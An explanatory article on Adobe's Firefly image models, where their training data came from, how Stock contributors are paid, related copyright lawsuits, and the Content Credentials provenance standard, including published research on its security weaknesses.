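# Adobe's Firefly models, Content Credentials and AI policy advocacy

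## Adobe's AI and anti-forgery work before Firefly

Adobe is a software company based in San Jose, California, best known for the image editor Photoshop and for Acrobat, which creates and shares PDF documents. It also sells Illustrator for graphics and Premiere for video, and runs a business that powers other companies' websites and online shops. In *Written Testimony of Dana Rao* (Rao, 2023), Adobe's general counsel at the time told a US Senate subcommittee that the company's customers include war photographers, fashion designers, advertising staff and large corporations.

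Adobe sells image-editing tools to people who make images for a living. A photographer who wants to remove a blemish in seconds also wants credit for the picture and wants viewers to trust it. Since March 2023 Adobe has sold its own generative AI models under the name Firefly, which it markets as trained on licensed material. It also leads an effort to attach signed records of origin to files, and it lobbies governments on both subjects. The work on records of origin began in 2019, more than three years before Firefly.

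### Terms

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images, sound or video on request. To build one for images, a developer starts with hundreds of millions of labelled pictures. As Rao described the process to the senators, training repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its pictures fit the words of the request. A user can then type a description of a scene that no one has photographed and get a new image of it.

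Some developers license those pictures from the rights holders, often through a marketplace such as Adobe Stock, where photographers and illustrators offer their work. Others use software to copy, or "scrape", pictures from public web pages, usually without asking anyone. Whether US law allows scraping for this purpose depends largely on fair use, a doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted work without permission, including parody, research and "transformative" uses. Rao, Adobe's chief lawyer, told the senators that training would typically count as transformative because a model is software and very different from a picture. He thought the defence might still fail if the model's output was substantially similar to a work in its training data. Although Rao considered the legal case for training on other people's pictures fairly good, Adobe chose licensed images for its first Firefly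 model.

Provenance is the record of where a file came from and how it has changed. Ordinary image files carry a little of this record as metadata, which is information stored alongside the picture, such as the camera model, the date or the photographer's name. Anyone with basic software can rewrite metadata, and most pictures have lost it by the time they appear on a web page.

A digital signature makes it possible to detect when someone has rewritten the record. The signer's software computes a hash, a short string of characters that serves as the file's fingerprint and changes if even one pixel does. The software then signs the hash with a secret key that only the signer holds. Anyone can use the matching public key to verify who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. The signature cannot establish that the event in a photograph happened as the caption describes, and it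 does not stop anyone from deleting the record.

### Sensei and Project VoCo

Adobe had used AI in its products for over a decade by the time of Rao's testimony. From 2016 until Firefly, it grouped much of this work under the brand name Adobe Sensei, which covered many separate features. The company also used the name for experiments shown on stage at Adobe MAX, its annual conference. In 2019, it billed the demonstrations that drew on AI and machine learning as "powered by Adobe Sensei", according to Adobe Research's *From Animation to Audio to Augmented Reality* (2019).

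Project VoCo attracted far more attention than most experiments at the 2016 conference. Zeyu Jin, an Adobe developer, presented the prototype, which came from a collaboration with Princeton University. Jin described it as doing for audio what Photoshop does for photography, and No Film School (2016) reported a live demonstration in which he added words to a recording in the speaker's own voice. The user selected a clip of speech, opened an edit box and typed. Princeton Engineering describes a screen much like that of any audio editor, but with a written transcript alongside the sound wave. When the user typed a new word into the transcript, the software changed the audio to match.

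VoCo needed about 20 minutes of the target's speech. A text-to-speech program first spoke the new word in a generic voice, and a voice-conversion program then reshaped that sound to match the target's voice. In the team's own studies, listeners often could not distinguish the result from the original voice. *What sorcery is this?*, published by fxguide, corrected many observers' assumption that VoCo used the 20 minutes of speech to train a neural network.

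The obvious use for VoCo was to fix an actor's flawed line without a new recording session. Critics pointed out that it could also fake a politician's words. Adobe never released VoCo, although earlier stage demonstrations had often ended up in its products. The encyclopedia entry *Adobe VoCo* records a later explanation that the software was only ever a research prototype, so it is unclear how much the public reaction mattered. In 2023 Adobe added a related feature to Premiere Pro that lets editors cut video by editing an automatic transcript.

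### A detector for Photoshopped faces

Adobe's researchers also worked on detecting manipulated images. Richard Zhang and Oliver Wang of Adobe Research had been discussing how AI was making images easier to create, and wondered whether it could also help tell doctored pictures from originals. Kunz (2020), in *Advancing the Science of Image Forensics*, writes that they chose to focus on a single Photoshop feature, Face-Aware Liquify, which reshapes a face with simple controls such as nose width or the distance between the eyes. They joined three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, with funding from DARPA, the US defence research agency.

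Their main obstacle was that no large collection of hand-altered faces existed. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Photoshopped Faces by Scripting Photoshop*, solved this by having Photoshop make the forgeries. They collected real faces from Flickr and from Open Images, a public research collection, and wrote a script that warped each one six times by moving the tool's 16 controls at random. This produced a training set of more than a million faces, about six in seven of them warped. Much of this material came from scraping, a practice Adobe would later avoid for Firefly's first model. For a more realistic test, the team hired a professional artist to alter 50 photographs, half to make the subject more attractive and half to change the expression.

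Wang and colleagues recruited 40 people online for the human comparison. Participants saw pairs of photographs, one real and one altered, and had to pick the altered one. Each pair appeared side by side for six seconds. Participants practised on 15 pairs and then judged 35 more. The researchers tested their detector on the same kind of choice and on the harder task of judging single photographs. They built three versions of the detector, and the ranges below cover all three.

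| Test | Human viewers | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic edits, in pairs | 53.5% correct | 98.9–100% |
| Artist's edits, in pairs | 71.1% | 96–98% |
| Artist's edits, one at a time | no test | 83–90% |
| Artist's edits after upload to Facebook, one at a time | no test | 55–67% |

Guessing would score 50% in every row. Adobe's publicity used the top row, where Adobe Research's *Image Forensics* (2019) reported 53% for people and up to 99% for the software. That is a fair summary, but the test was narrow. Outside a laboratory, viewers aren't given the original for comparison, and most pictures reach them through a platform that has compressed them. The high-resolution version of the software was the most accurate on clean files, but its score fell to 55% after Facebook had processed the images. The version trained on deliberately degraded images did best under those conditions, at 67%.

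The detector appears to have relied on fine traces in the pixels, which compression and blurring erase. Heavy blur reduced its accuracy to chance, and printing and rescanning a set of photographs cut it from 94% to 69%. The detector was also less accurate on a different kind of edit, scoring 64% on pictures the artist had warped with Photoshop's general Liquify brush, which is closely related to the face tool. A second network, which estimated how far each part of the face had moved, could often partly reverse the warp but not restore the original exactly. On the project's web page, Wang and colleagues called detection "by no means a solved problem", and Gavin Miller, then head of Adobe Research, said the best defence would be a public that knew how easily pictures could be changed.

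### Why Adobe turned to recording origin

Even the good scores are less useful than they look, because most photographs in circulation are not forgeries. In the artist test, the high-resolution detector correctly classified 84% of the altered photographs and 96% of the untouched ones. At those rates, if a newspaper ran it on 10,000 pictures, 100 of them altered, it would flag 84 of the altered pictures and 396 genuine ones, so more than four in five of its alarms would be false.

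Rao made a version of this argument in a Wall Street Journal interview that To Vima republished. Rao said people would stop trusting a detector unless it was about 99% accurate, and that Adobe had seen accuracy "more like 60%". Rao did not name the detector, though the figure falls within the range of the Facebook results. *An Introduction to the Content Authenticity Initiative* (Parsons, 2020) cited a similar figure, 65%, from the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a public contest for software that spots AI-altered video.

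Even as detectors improve, forgers can also test a fake against them and adjust it until it passes, while the people building detectors have to wait for examples of each new technique. Rao called this an "arms race" in an interview for *How Adobe plans to fight the scourge of deepfakes* (Vanian, 2020). By April 2023, Andy Parsons, who directed Adobe's provenance work, was telling Tech Brew (2023) that detection would soon be "effectively impossible" at the scale of social media. Rao also told the Journal that millions of people may have seen and believed a fake by the time a platform labels it.

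Adobe's alternative was to let honest people document their work. In Rao's words, the question became "how do we help people prove what's true?" A photographer's camera or editing software would record what happened to a picture and sign the record, and a viewer could look it up. The scheme does not depend on spotting forgeries, so better forgeries do not defeat it the way they defeat detection. However, it provides no information about pictures without a record, which are the majority.

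Rao's account presents the change of course as a direct response to failed detection, which is probably too simple. Rao gave the interview about four years after the event, and Parsons's 65% figure comes from a presentation a year after Adobe had announced its provenance project. The announcement, Adobe's *Introducing the Content Authenticity Initiative* (2019), describes letting creators identify themselves and disclose how much they have modified their work, which Adobe's customers wanted anyway. It does not mention deepfakes or detection. The project's designers did not reject detection either. In their 2020 white paper, *The Content Authenticity Initiative*, Rosenthol, Parsons and colleagues listed it with public education and provenance as one of three necessary efforts, but predicted that it would "struggle to keep pace".

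### The CAI and C2PA

Adobe announced the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI) on 4 November 2019 at its MAX conference in Los Angeles, together with The New York Times Company and Twitter. Zhang presented the face detector on the main stage at the same conference. The three partners covered the path of a news picture from editing software to publisher to social network, and MediaPost's *Adobe, NYT, Twitter Team To Authenticate Digital Content 'Attribution'* reported that Adobe had already shown a prototype inside Photoshop. (The Times has since had trouble with Adobe's labels: in November 2026 it told freelance photographers to avoid Photoshop 2027, whose AI features may mark their pictures as AI-generated, as *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* (2026) relates.)

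The white paper followed in August 2020. Its authors came from Adobe, the Times, the BBC, Microsoft, the Canadian broadcaster CBC, universities, the photo-verification company Truepic and WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video. Parsons explained in *CAI Achieves Milestone* that the central idea was to replace metadata that anyone could corrupt with signed statements about a file. The design let people leave out or remove details, including their names, because a photographer working under a dictatorship may need to stay anonymous. In October 2020 Adobe unveiled a first tool for news photographs, with an icon that readers could click to see who took a picture, where they took it and how it was edited.

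Microsoft and the BBC were meanwhile leading a similar effort for news, called Project Origin. A record is useful only if other programs and websites can read it, so competing formats would have limited both efforts. On 22 February 2021 Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) to combine the two sets of specifications. C2PA (2021) described the goal as a system that covers an image from the device that captures it to the person who views it, which helps to explain why the chip designers Arm and Intel took part. Twitter joined in May. The coalition published a draft in September 2021 and the first full specification in January 2022.

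The two bodies are easy to confuse, partly because Adobe helped to found both. C2PA writes the technical standard, which any company may use without paying royalties. It is a project of the Joint Development Foundation, a legal home for standards groups within the Linux Foundation. The CAI, which Adobe still leads, persuades companies and individuals to adopt the standard and builds open tools for them. It had 1,500 members in July 2023, and Adobe Research has since put the number at over 6,000. Content Credentials are records that follow the C2PA standard. C2PA (2025) states explicitly that they do not show whether the information in them is true. Checking one establishes that the record is intact, that it belongs to the file, and that its signer is on a list of trusted signers.

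### The people behind the work

Parsons has been the CAI's public face since its early days. He signed the white paper's announcement as the CAI's director, and an undated Adobe author page lists him as senior director. Leonard Rosenthol, Adobe's senior principal architect for PDF and for content authenticity, co-wrote the white paper and has held a chair's role at C2PA, as he told the panel in *Copyright and Tech Paper Trail* (2025). Microsoft's Andrew Jenks was C2PA's chairperson when he spoke alongside Parsons at the event recorded in CSIS's *We Hold These Truths*.

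Rao was the executive sponsor and the person who most often made the case to reporters and legislators. Rao had spent 11 years at Microsoft and six running Adobe's intellectual property and litigation work before becoming general counsel in June 2018, and later also became chief trust officer. Rao left in autumn 2024. Gloria Chen, Adobe's chief people officer, ran the legal department until May 2025, when the company hired Louise Pentland from the streaming company Roku, as The Global Legal Post's *Photoshop-maker Adobe taps streaming platform Roku for next legal chief* reported. Pentland became chief legal officer and also took over government relations. She still held the post in November 2026, when Mitchell (2026) interviewed her for *Adobe pushes for global AI creator protections* about Adobe's campaign for a law against commercial AI imitation of artists' styles.

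## How Firefly is trained, checked and sold

Adobe markets Firefly as "commercially safe", meaning that customers can publish its output with little risk of a copyright claim. That assurance depends mostly on where the training images came from. Adobe also filters the models' inputs and outputs, and it promises to cover large customers' costs if they are sued.

### What Adobe trains on

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Adobe's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers Firefly Image Model 5, which the company released in the EU on 28 October 2025. Adobe trained the model on more than a billion images and between 10,000 and 1 million hours of stock video, and collected the last of the material in September 2025. The summary form has separate questions about each kind of source.

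| Source | Adobe's answer for Image Model 5 |
|---|---|
| Collections licensed from rights holders or their agents | Yes, images and video |
| Other private collections from third parties | Yes, images and video; no names given |
| Public datasets | Yes: OpenImages v7 and others under permissive licences |
| Web crawlers | No |
| Images found by searching websites | A limited number in the public domain or under CC0, from sites such as Flickr |
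| Customers' files, prompts and other activity | No |
| AI images made by Adobe or on its behalf | Yes, from Image Model 5 itself and an internal model |

CC0 is a notice by which owners give up their rights in a work. Adobe says it looked for CC0 images between March 2023 and May 2024 on sites that allowed downloads, including museum and school sites. It also says it did not rely on the EU's copyright exception for text and data mining, which allows some copying without the owner's permission.

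These answers largely support Adobe's claim that it had permission to use its data, but they are more complicated than its marketing. On its page about its approach to generative AI, Adobe says the data consists of licensed content, such as Adobe Stock, and public-domain works whose copyright has expired, and that it pays Stock contributors. OpenImages counts as licensed, but a permissive licence lets anyone reuse a picture for free, so its photographers get nothing from Firefly. Some of them probably chose that licence years before image generators existed. The unnamed private collections are harder to assess because outsiders cannot check what they contain. The form defines them as data obtained outside licensing deals with rights holders, for example from database companies or intermediaries. Adobe also does not state how much of the billion images came from each source.

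### How Stock contributors are paid

Photographers and illustrators who sell through Adobe Stock cannot opt out of having their work used to train Firefly, according to Adobe's FAQ for contributors, which says that their existing agreement permits training. Many of them accepted that agreement before Firefly existed, and Tom's Guide's *Adobe Firefly used thousands of Midjourney images in training* reported that some artists felt coerced. The policy is in tension with Rao's 2023 testimony, which promoted a "Do Not Train" tag that artists could attach to their work so that other companies' web crawlers would skip it.

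Contributors get an annual Firefly bonus on top of their ordinary sales income. Adobe made the fourth payment on 17 September 2026. It based each person's share on the work it had considered for training between 3 June 2025 and 2 June 2026, and on the number of licences that work had sold in the same period. The formula therefore rewards commercial popularity as well as any contribution to the model, so a photographer with many useful but slow-selling pictures may receive little.

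Adobe describes the bonus as discretionary and gives no rate, average or total, so contributors cannot work out what a picture earned. For three months it let bonus recipients withdraw as little as $1 instead of the usual $25, which suggests some payments are small.

### AI-generated pictures in the training data

Adobe has changed how it describes Firefly's training data. Rao told the Senate in July 2023 that the company had trained its first Firefly model "only on licensed images" from Adobe Stock, and that it might later add openly licensed and public-domain pictures. Two months later, *Adobe wants victims of GenAI impersonation to sue the impersonator* (Meyer, 2023) quoted a longer list from Rao that included "moderated generative AI content". That phrase could mean pictures from a competitor's model, though few readers would have guessed it.

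Bloomberg reported in April 2024 that AI-generated images made up about 5% of Firefly's training data, and that some came from Midjourney, a rival image generator. Bloomberg drew on Adobe's own statements in a Discord discussion group, according to The Decoder's *Adobe trained its AI image generator on Midjourney images, but it's complicated*. Contributors had made the images and uploaded them for sale on Adobe Stock, and Adobe included them in the training set with everything else. For a model trained on hundreds of millions of pictures, 5% would be millions of images.

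Adobe replied that AI-generated images were "a very small subset" of Stock submissions and that all submissions went through rigorous moderation. According to the statement reprinted by Tom's Guide, moderators check for trademarks, recognisable characters, logos and artists' names. These checks cover what is visible in an image, but the objection was about how the images were made. Midjourney has never disclosed its training data, and many people suspect that it scraped pictures without permission. If so, Firefly learned indirectly from the kind of work Adobe said it avoided.

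A licence from the uploader may also be worth less for an AI image than for a photograph. Rao had told the same Senate hearing that raw AI output might not qualify for copyright, in which case the uploader has little to license. The Decoder added that Midjourney's terms prohibited using its images to train other models. None of this shows that Firefly's output infringes copyright, and it damages Adobe's claim of legal safety less than its claim to treat artists better than its rivals do.

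Adobe probably still trains on AI-generated pictures from Stock. Its contributor FAQ lists generative AI content among the work it considered for training up to June 2026, and Adobe pays bonuses for that content. However, "considered" is weaker than "used", and the company gives no current percentage. The EU summary does not settle the matter, because its question about synthetic data covers only images that the developer made or commissioned. A Midjourney picture that a contributor uploaded to Stock would fall under licensed collections, and the form has no question about how the work in those collections was made.

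AI images on Adobe Stock have also caused trouble with buyers and artists. In November 2023 critics accused Adobe of failing to moderate AI images of the Israel–Hamas war, which a careless publisher could mistake for news photographs. Other sellers uploaded AI versions of living artists' work. Adobe says it has since overhauled its moderation rules and made it easier to report submissions that use an artist's name or style without permission. According to Creative Bloq's *Is Adobe Firefly still a safe AI model* (November 2026), Adobe maintains that resemblance alone does not prove copying.

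### Filters and ethics review

Before training, Adobe runs software over all the images to find and remove child sexual abuse material, and uses classifiers and human moderators to screen for other harmful content. Rao told the senators that a moderation team also filters Stock images again before they enter the Firefly dataset, to keep brands and copyrighted characters out of the output. Saveri Law Firm's *E. Molly Tanzer v. Adobe Inc* (2026) quotes a brochure in which Adobe told business customers that people verify the images for copyright compliance. This can hardly mean that they look carefully at every image in a set the size of Image Model 5's, because checking a billion images at ten seconds each would take nearly 1,400 years of full-time work.

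Adobe says it also has safeguards on the user's prompt, during generation and on the finished picture. If a user asks for a picture in a named artist's style, Firefly is supposed to return something else. Ely Greenfield, then Adobe's chief technology officer, said at the launch in 2023 that it would not produce an image "aping that person's style". Adobe's user guidelines also prohibit pornographic, hateful and graphically violent material, and content that infringes other people's rights. Firefly uses Content Credentials to label its output as AI-generated.

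Adobe bases its internal review on the principles of accountability, responsibility and transparency. Teams building an AI feature fill in an impact assessment, and those with riskier features go before a review board of Adobe employees. Because the review is internal, outsiders see its results mainly when a product has a fault. Some faults are simple to correct. For example, early Firefly images often showed hands with more than five fingers, so the product team added more pictures of hands to the training data.

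Adobe has had more difficulty with bias. Rao had told the senators that a model trained on narrow data might draw every lawyer as a man, and that Adobe wanted results that reflected society. In March 2024 Semafor reported that Firefly had applied similar variety to historical scenes where it was inaccurate, producing Black soldiers fighting for Nazi Germany and Black delegates at the US Constitutional Convention of 1787. Google had paused its Gemini model's pictures of people over similar errors a few weeks earlier. Adobe answered that it had not designed Firefly to make photorealistic pictures of real or historical events. That is a reasonable description of a design tool, but users can still request such pictures. The episode also showed that training a model on licensed data does not make its pictures accurate.

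Adobe Research has worked with university groups on two methods. Concept ablation retrains a finished model so that it no longer produces a chosen character or style. Data attribution estimates which training images most influenced a given output, and could one day provide a fairer basis for paying contributors.

### From one image model to a shop for many

Firefly began as a set of in-house models for images and decorative text. *Firefly has evolved* (Moltenbrey, 2026) divides its history into three periods: Adobe's own models, access to other companies' models in 2024 and 2025, and the current use of AI agents to carry out whole workflows. Adobe released Image Model 2 in October 2023 and Image Model 3 in April 2024, with better composition, lighting and photographic detail. The Firefly Video Model entered public beta in February 2025, followed by Image Model 4 in April and Image Model 5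 in October.

In *Adobe solves one of AI's most maddening problems*, May (2026) illustrated Adobe's new features with a cartoon character made with Image Model 5, so the model was still in use in June 2026. At the MAX conference that November, Adobe (2026) named new image and video models under the heading of expanded choice, all of them from other companies. These models included ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, Kling 4.0, two versions of OpenAI's GPT Image 2.6 and Google's Nano Banana 2.1.

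The name "Firefly" therefore covers both the models Adobe trained on its own data and an app that also sells access to partner companies' models, which have entirely different training histories. Adobe says its contracts forbid these partners to train on customers' content. This protects customers' files but doesn't affect what the partners had already used to build their models. On its policy page, Adobe describes the outside models as useful "particularly for idea generation", but in November 2026 it was advertising the whole app as a way to get from first idea to finished work.

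### What the indemnity covers

Adobe markets Firefly as safe for commercial use. Since the summer of 2023, it has also offered enterprise customers a contract that covers their legal costs if a third party brings a copyright suit over pictures they made with Firefly. Ordinary subscribers, including most freelance designers, do not get this protection.

An indemnity of this kind covers what the model contributed. It generally excludes claims that arise from something the customer supplied or did later, such as uploading a competitor's logo as a reference picture or editing the output until it resembles a famous character. The details depend on the customer's contract and on which Firefly features it covers. The indemnity is some evidence that Adobe's models do not regularly produce infringing pictures, because Adobe would lose money if they did. It does not establish that the training data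 was clean, since a company might also offer an indemnity because it merely thinks the risk is small.

The assurance does not automatically extend to the partner models. Creative Bloq pointed out after MAX that Adobe never made its clean-data claim about OpenAI's or ByteDance's training sets, and that users have to assess each partner's terms. Adobe explains the difference in its documentation, but Creative Bloq argued that the explanation should appear when users generate content.

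Adobe's Creative Agent, which carries out tasks from written instructions, has an Auto-Select setting that chooses the model. Someone who relies on it could get an image from an outside model without choosing one, so an agency that needs indemnified work would have to check which model made each image.

### The 2024 Terms of Use dispute

Many customers already doubted Adobe's promises about their own files. In early June 2024 the company required users to accept updated terms to keep using its software. In one passage, Adobe wrote that it might access their content through "automated and manual methods". Artists took this as permission to train Firefly on their work, and some professionals worried about files they had promised to keep confidential. The terms also gave Adobe a broad licence to use customers' content in running its services, which some readers mistook for a claim of ownership.

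Adobe said that it had never trained Firefly on customers' content and that the wording mostly concerned routine operations and checks for illegal material. It published rewritten terms on 18 June. According to Adobe, they now state explicitly that it does not train Firefly on users' content and that users own what they make. The promise does not cover work submitted for sale on Adobe Stock, which falls under a separate agreement. Adobe repeated the denial in its EU summary in November 2025. The dispute seems to have been more about bad drafting and low trust than about a change in practice. Still, the new terms gave customers a contractual commitment, whereas before they had mostly relied on Adobe's statements.

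### Acrobat and the lawsuits over language models

Adobe's promises about licensed data apply to Firefly, which makes pictures, video and sound. The company's document products use language models instead. Acrobat AI Assistant, which summarises PDFs and answers questions about them, launched in 2024 using outside models, including OpenAI's through Microsoft's cloud service. Adobe said that it could switch between suppliers and that it barred them from training on customers' documents. In March 2026 it announced that it would also bring Nvidia's Nemotron language models to Acrobat.

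Adobe's researchers have also built SlimLM, a family of small language models designed to help with documents on devices such as phones. Adobe has said it trained SlimLM on SlimPajama-627B, according to Dataconomy's *Adobe is sued for using pirated books to train AI* (2025). SlimPajama-627B is a public collection of text that the chip company Cerebras released in 2023 as a cleaned-up copy of an earlier collection, RedPajama.

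Three authors have filed proposed class actions against Adobe over SlimLM, all in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Elizabeth Lyon, who writes guides for non-fiction authors, filed the first on 16 December 2025, according to Law360's *Lyon v. Adobe Inc* (2025). She alleges that the training text contained pirated copies of books, including her own. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Complaint in Lyon v. Adobe* (2025) reports that her only claim is direct copyright infringement. Arthur Kleiner sued in February 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *Adobe Hit With Copyright Suit Over Training AI on Pirated Books* (2026) reported that his complaint names RedPajama and Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages.

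E. Molly Tanzer, a novelist, filed the third suit in May 2026. Her lawyers at Saveri Law Firm say a programmer compiled about 196,640 books from Bibliotik, a pirate library, into a dataset called Books3, which was then copied into RedPajama and from there into SlimPajama. The hosting site Hugging Face withdrew Books3 in October 2023 over reported copyright infringement, but SlimPajama remained available there until 2026.

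Adobe's own statement about SlimPajama gives this part of the case a solid basis, but the authors still have to prove that their books were in the copy Adobe used, and Adobe may argue that the training was fair use. Tanzer's other main allegation, that Adobe helped train Nemotron on millions of pirated books, relies much more on inference. Adobe announced in 2024 that it was using its PDF software to build datasets for Nemotron. Tanzer's lawyers estimate from Nvidia's published figures that an early Nemotron model was trained on about 1.9 million books, and they argue that nobody could have licensed so many.

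Authors suing Nvidia in a separate case have since made a more specific version of that allegation. Their amended complaint, filed on 24 November 2026, draws on internal Nvidia documents, according to *Nvidia Accused of Seeding Pirated Books via BitTorrent* (Faisal, 2026). They allege that Nvidia shared pirated books with Adobe through a "PDF Extraction Project" of 250 million pages, some of them from pirate libraries. The authors believe their own books were among those shared but have no direct knowledge of it, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Seeded Pirated Books and Shared Them With Adobe, Authors Allege* (2026).

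None of these suits concerns Firefly's training data, but Tanzer's lawyers cite Firefly in their case against Adobe. They argue that since Adobe pays photographers for training on their pictures, it knows it should pay authors too. The same judge is hearing the Lyon and Kleiner cases. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, by June 2026 Adobe had answered Lyon's consolidated complaint, and Tanzer's suit was also pending. No court had yet ruled on whether Adobe infringed anyone's copyright.

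## How Content Credentials work and where they fail

Content Credentials attach a signed block of statements, which C2PA calls a manifest, to a file. Suppose a freelance photographer takes a picture at a street festival with a Leica M11-P or a Nikon Z9, both of which can record credentials from the moment of capture, according to Adobe's *Content Credentials overview*. She then uses a generative tool in Photoshop to remove a litter bin, exports the result as a JPEG and posts it on a website that deletes metadata.

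### From the camera to the website

When a photographer presses the shutter, the camera's software writes statements about the picture, such as the camera model and the time. One of the statements is a hash of the image, which ties the record to that file. The software then hashes every statement, collects those hashes in a short "claim" and signs it with a secret key. It also adds a certificate, in which an outside authority confirms who holds that key. Anyone with the file can recompute the hashes, check the signature and see whether the certificate's issuer is on a list of trusted authorities.

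Removing the litter bin changes the pixels, so the camera's hash no longer matches. Photoshop therefore writes a second manifest with a new hash and signature. It keeps the camera's manifest inside the new one, and if she combines several pictures, each keeps its own history, as Adobe's *Generative AI content transparency* explains. The new manifest can record the application, the AI model, the time of the edit and whether AI generated the whole picture or only modified it.

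A viewer can now check that Adobe's software signed this version and can read what the camera recorded. But the viewer cannot recompute the camera's hash, because the original pixels are no longer in the file, and has to trust that Photoshop checked the hash when the photographer opened the picture.

Photoshop embeds the manifest in the JPEG when it exports the file. Brinsa (2026), in *Your AI Policy Ends Where the Auto Setting Begins*, used Photoshop's Generative Fill on a picture and exported the result in four formats. The JPEG, PNG and WebP files all carried the manifest, but the BMP file did not, because that format has no place to store it.

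The website then deletes the metadata, including both manifests. The picture looks the same, but visitors have no record to check. They can't conclude from the missing record that the picture is fake, since a genuine photograph would lose its record in the same way.

### Recovering a lost manifest

Adobe tries to solve the problem of deleted metadata with "durable" Content Credentials, which combine the manifest with a watermark and a fingerprint. The watermark is a faint change to the pixels that software can read but people can hardly see. TrustMark, a watermark developed by Adobe's researchers, holds about 100 bits. That is far too few for a manifest, so the watermark carries an identifier for a manifest stored online. Software computes the fingerprint from the picture's appearance, without altering the picture. Unlike an ordinary hash, the fingerprint changes little when someone resizes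 or compresses the file.

If the photographer had added both before posting, a checking tool could read the identifier from the website's copy and fetch the manifest. It could also search a database for a matching fingerprint. Adobe Research says its watermarks survive JPEG compression, cropping, screenshots and processing by social media sites. In 2024, Adobe Research scientist Shruti Agarwal demonstrated a watermark that survived printing.

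A recovered manifest is weaker evidence than an embedded one. The website has probably recompressed the picture, so the hash in the manifest will not match the copy on the page. The watermark shows that the copy came from the signed picture, but someone may have altered the copy since. A manifest and a watermark can also contradict each other, and the viewer then has to decide which to believe.

In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study of these methods, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) favoured combining a secure manifest with a watermark. They thought fingerprints could not provide high-confidence results and would be expensive to run at scale, though investigators could still use them in manual checks.

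Adobe also uses "durable" more loosely, applying it to embedded metadata in its documentation for the labels it introduced in August 2026. Adobe acknowledges there that whether the metadata survives outside its own applications depends on other platforms. A photographer who read only that page might expect more protection than she would get on a site that deletes metadata.

### The icon, the web app and the training preference

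On websites that support Content Credentials, readers can hover over a small "CR" icon on the picture to view the record. For other sites, Adobe offers a Chrome extension and a free web page called Inspect, where anyone can upload a file. Its Content Authenticity web app, still in beta in April 2026, lets creators attach a verified name and social media accounts to their work.

The app can also add a request that AI developers not train on the work. In April 2026 Adobe listed only its own Firefly and Spawning, a company that makes opt-out tools for artists, as supporting this request. Honouring it probably requires little change from Adobe, which says it used no web crawlers to train Firefly Image Model 5. Artists are more worried about developers that scrape the web, and none of the large ones was on Adobe's list. The request is also part of the credentials, so a site that deletes them may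 delete the request too.

The CAI publishes open-source tools for building on the standard. They include c2patool, a command-line program for reading and adding manifests, and development kits for several programming languages. The community news site anoni.net used the main library, c2pa-rs, to build a checker that runs in a web browser. The CAI also offers schools free teaching materials on media literacy.

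### Weaknesses in the standard

C2PA acknowledges that a picture can pass every check and still mislead. A photographer could stage a scene or photograph an AI image on a screen, and the camera would still sign the file. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) add in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* that a valid record may omit the disputed step. How much a viewer should believe therefore depends on how much they trust the signer.

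In April 2026, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, the US National Security Agency and the firm Hacker Factor published a more damaging analysis, *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*. They found that the specifications contain only two security promises and concluded that the specifications meet neither. They also set out three goals they think any such system needs.

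| Security goal | Promised by C2PA? | Weakness the team reported |
|---|---|---|
| Detect tampering with the credentials ("claim integrity") | Yes | Checking tools need not look for revoked certificates |
| Detect changes to the protected part of the file ("weak file integrity") | Yes | The same gap lets a forger use a stolen key |
| Agree on the time of signing ("timestamp agreement") | No | An attacker can replace the timestamp unnoticed |
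| Get the same verdict from every approved tool ("validator consistency") | No | Two approved tools disagreed about one image |
| Detect a change anywhere in the file ("strong file integrity") | No | The team changed a photograph's GPS location unnoticed |

Adam Horshack found a way to make a Nikon Z6 III sign an AI image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. When Golaszewski and colleagues later checked the image, Adobe's Inspect tool still reported the signature as valid, while Verifieddit, another approved tool, reported it as invalid. Neither tool showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

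Some of the weaknesses come from deliberate choices about privacy. C2PA made revocation checks optional because an online check can reveal which signer's files a person is looking at. It also lets signers exclude parts of a file from the hash, so a photographer can later delete her location without invalidating the signature. Google's Pixel 10 Pro put GPS data in such an excluded area, which let the team insert a false location. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that C2PA could protect privacy in safer ways, for example with downloadable lists of revoked certificates, which the specifications forbid.

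Credentials can also fail without an attack. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's secretary of state passed verification in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. The team attributes such failures partly to expired certificates. This is a serious problem for archives, since US federal law requires officials to keep certain election records for 22 months.

C2PA runs a conformance programme that approves products, but Golaszewski and colleagues say it relies largely on what companies report about themselves and does not examine their source code. They say that version 2.3 of the standard, from January 2026, and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their concerns.

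Some of the critics' worries also appear in the Microsoft study, which C2PA's Andrew Jenks co-wrote. Young and colleagues concluded that an offline camera cannot provide high-confidence provenance without a secure enclave, a protected area of the hardware that guards the signing process. They also warned of "reversal" attacks, which make genuine pictures appear synthetic and synthetic ones genuine. They suggested that public tools show only high-confidence results and leave weaker signals to forensic investigators.

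The two groups' accounts of the conformance programme differ but are compatible. Young and colleagues credit version 2.3 with security levels for signers' certificates, whereas Golaszewski and colleagues complain that the programme sets no security requirements for the tools that check signatures. They disagree more about what to do now. The Microsoft team wants C2PA used more widely, with careful display, while the critics say nobody should yet rely on it for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. The critics' caution seems right where a signature alone would settle a dispute, but an editor who also telephones the photographer can still get something useful from a manifest.

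### Who uses Content Credentials

Adobe says the CAI has more than 6,000 members, but that figure doesn't measure how many pictures carry credentials or how many readers see them. Camera makers have built signing into some models, including the Leica, Nikon and Google devices above. The AI developers Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon take part in C2PA, and Adobe automatically attaches credentials to Firefly's output.

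Readers see much less of this because each platform decides what to display. LinkedIn says it shows the icon on any image with Content Credentials. When Brinsa posted a Photoshop export there, the icon appeared while he was writing the post but disappeared once he published it, although a Firefly image kept its icon. A platform can therefore support the standard and still leave readers without a label, though one person's test can't show how often this happens.

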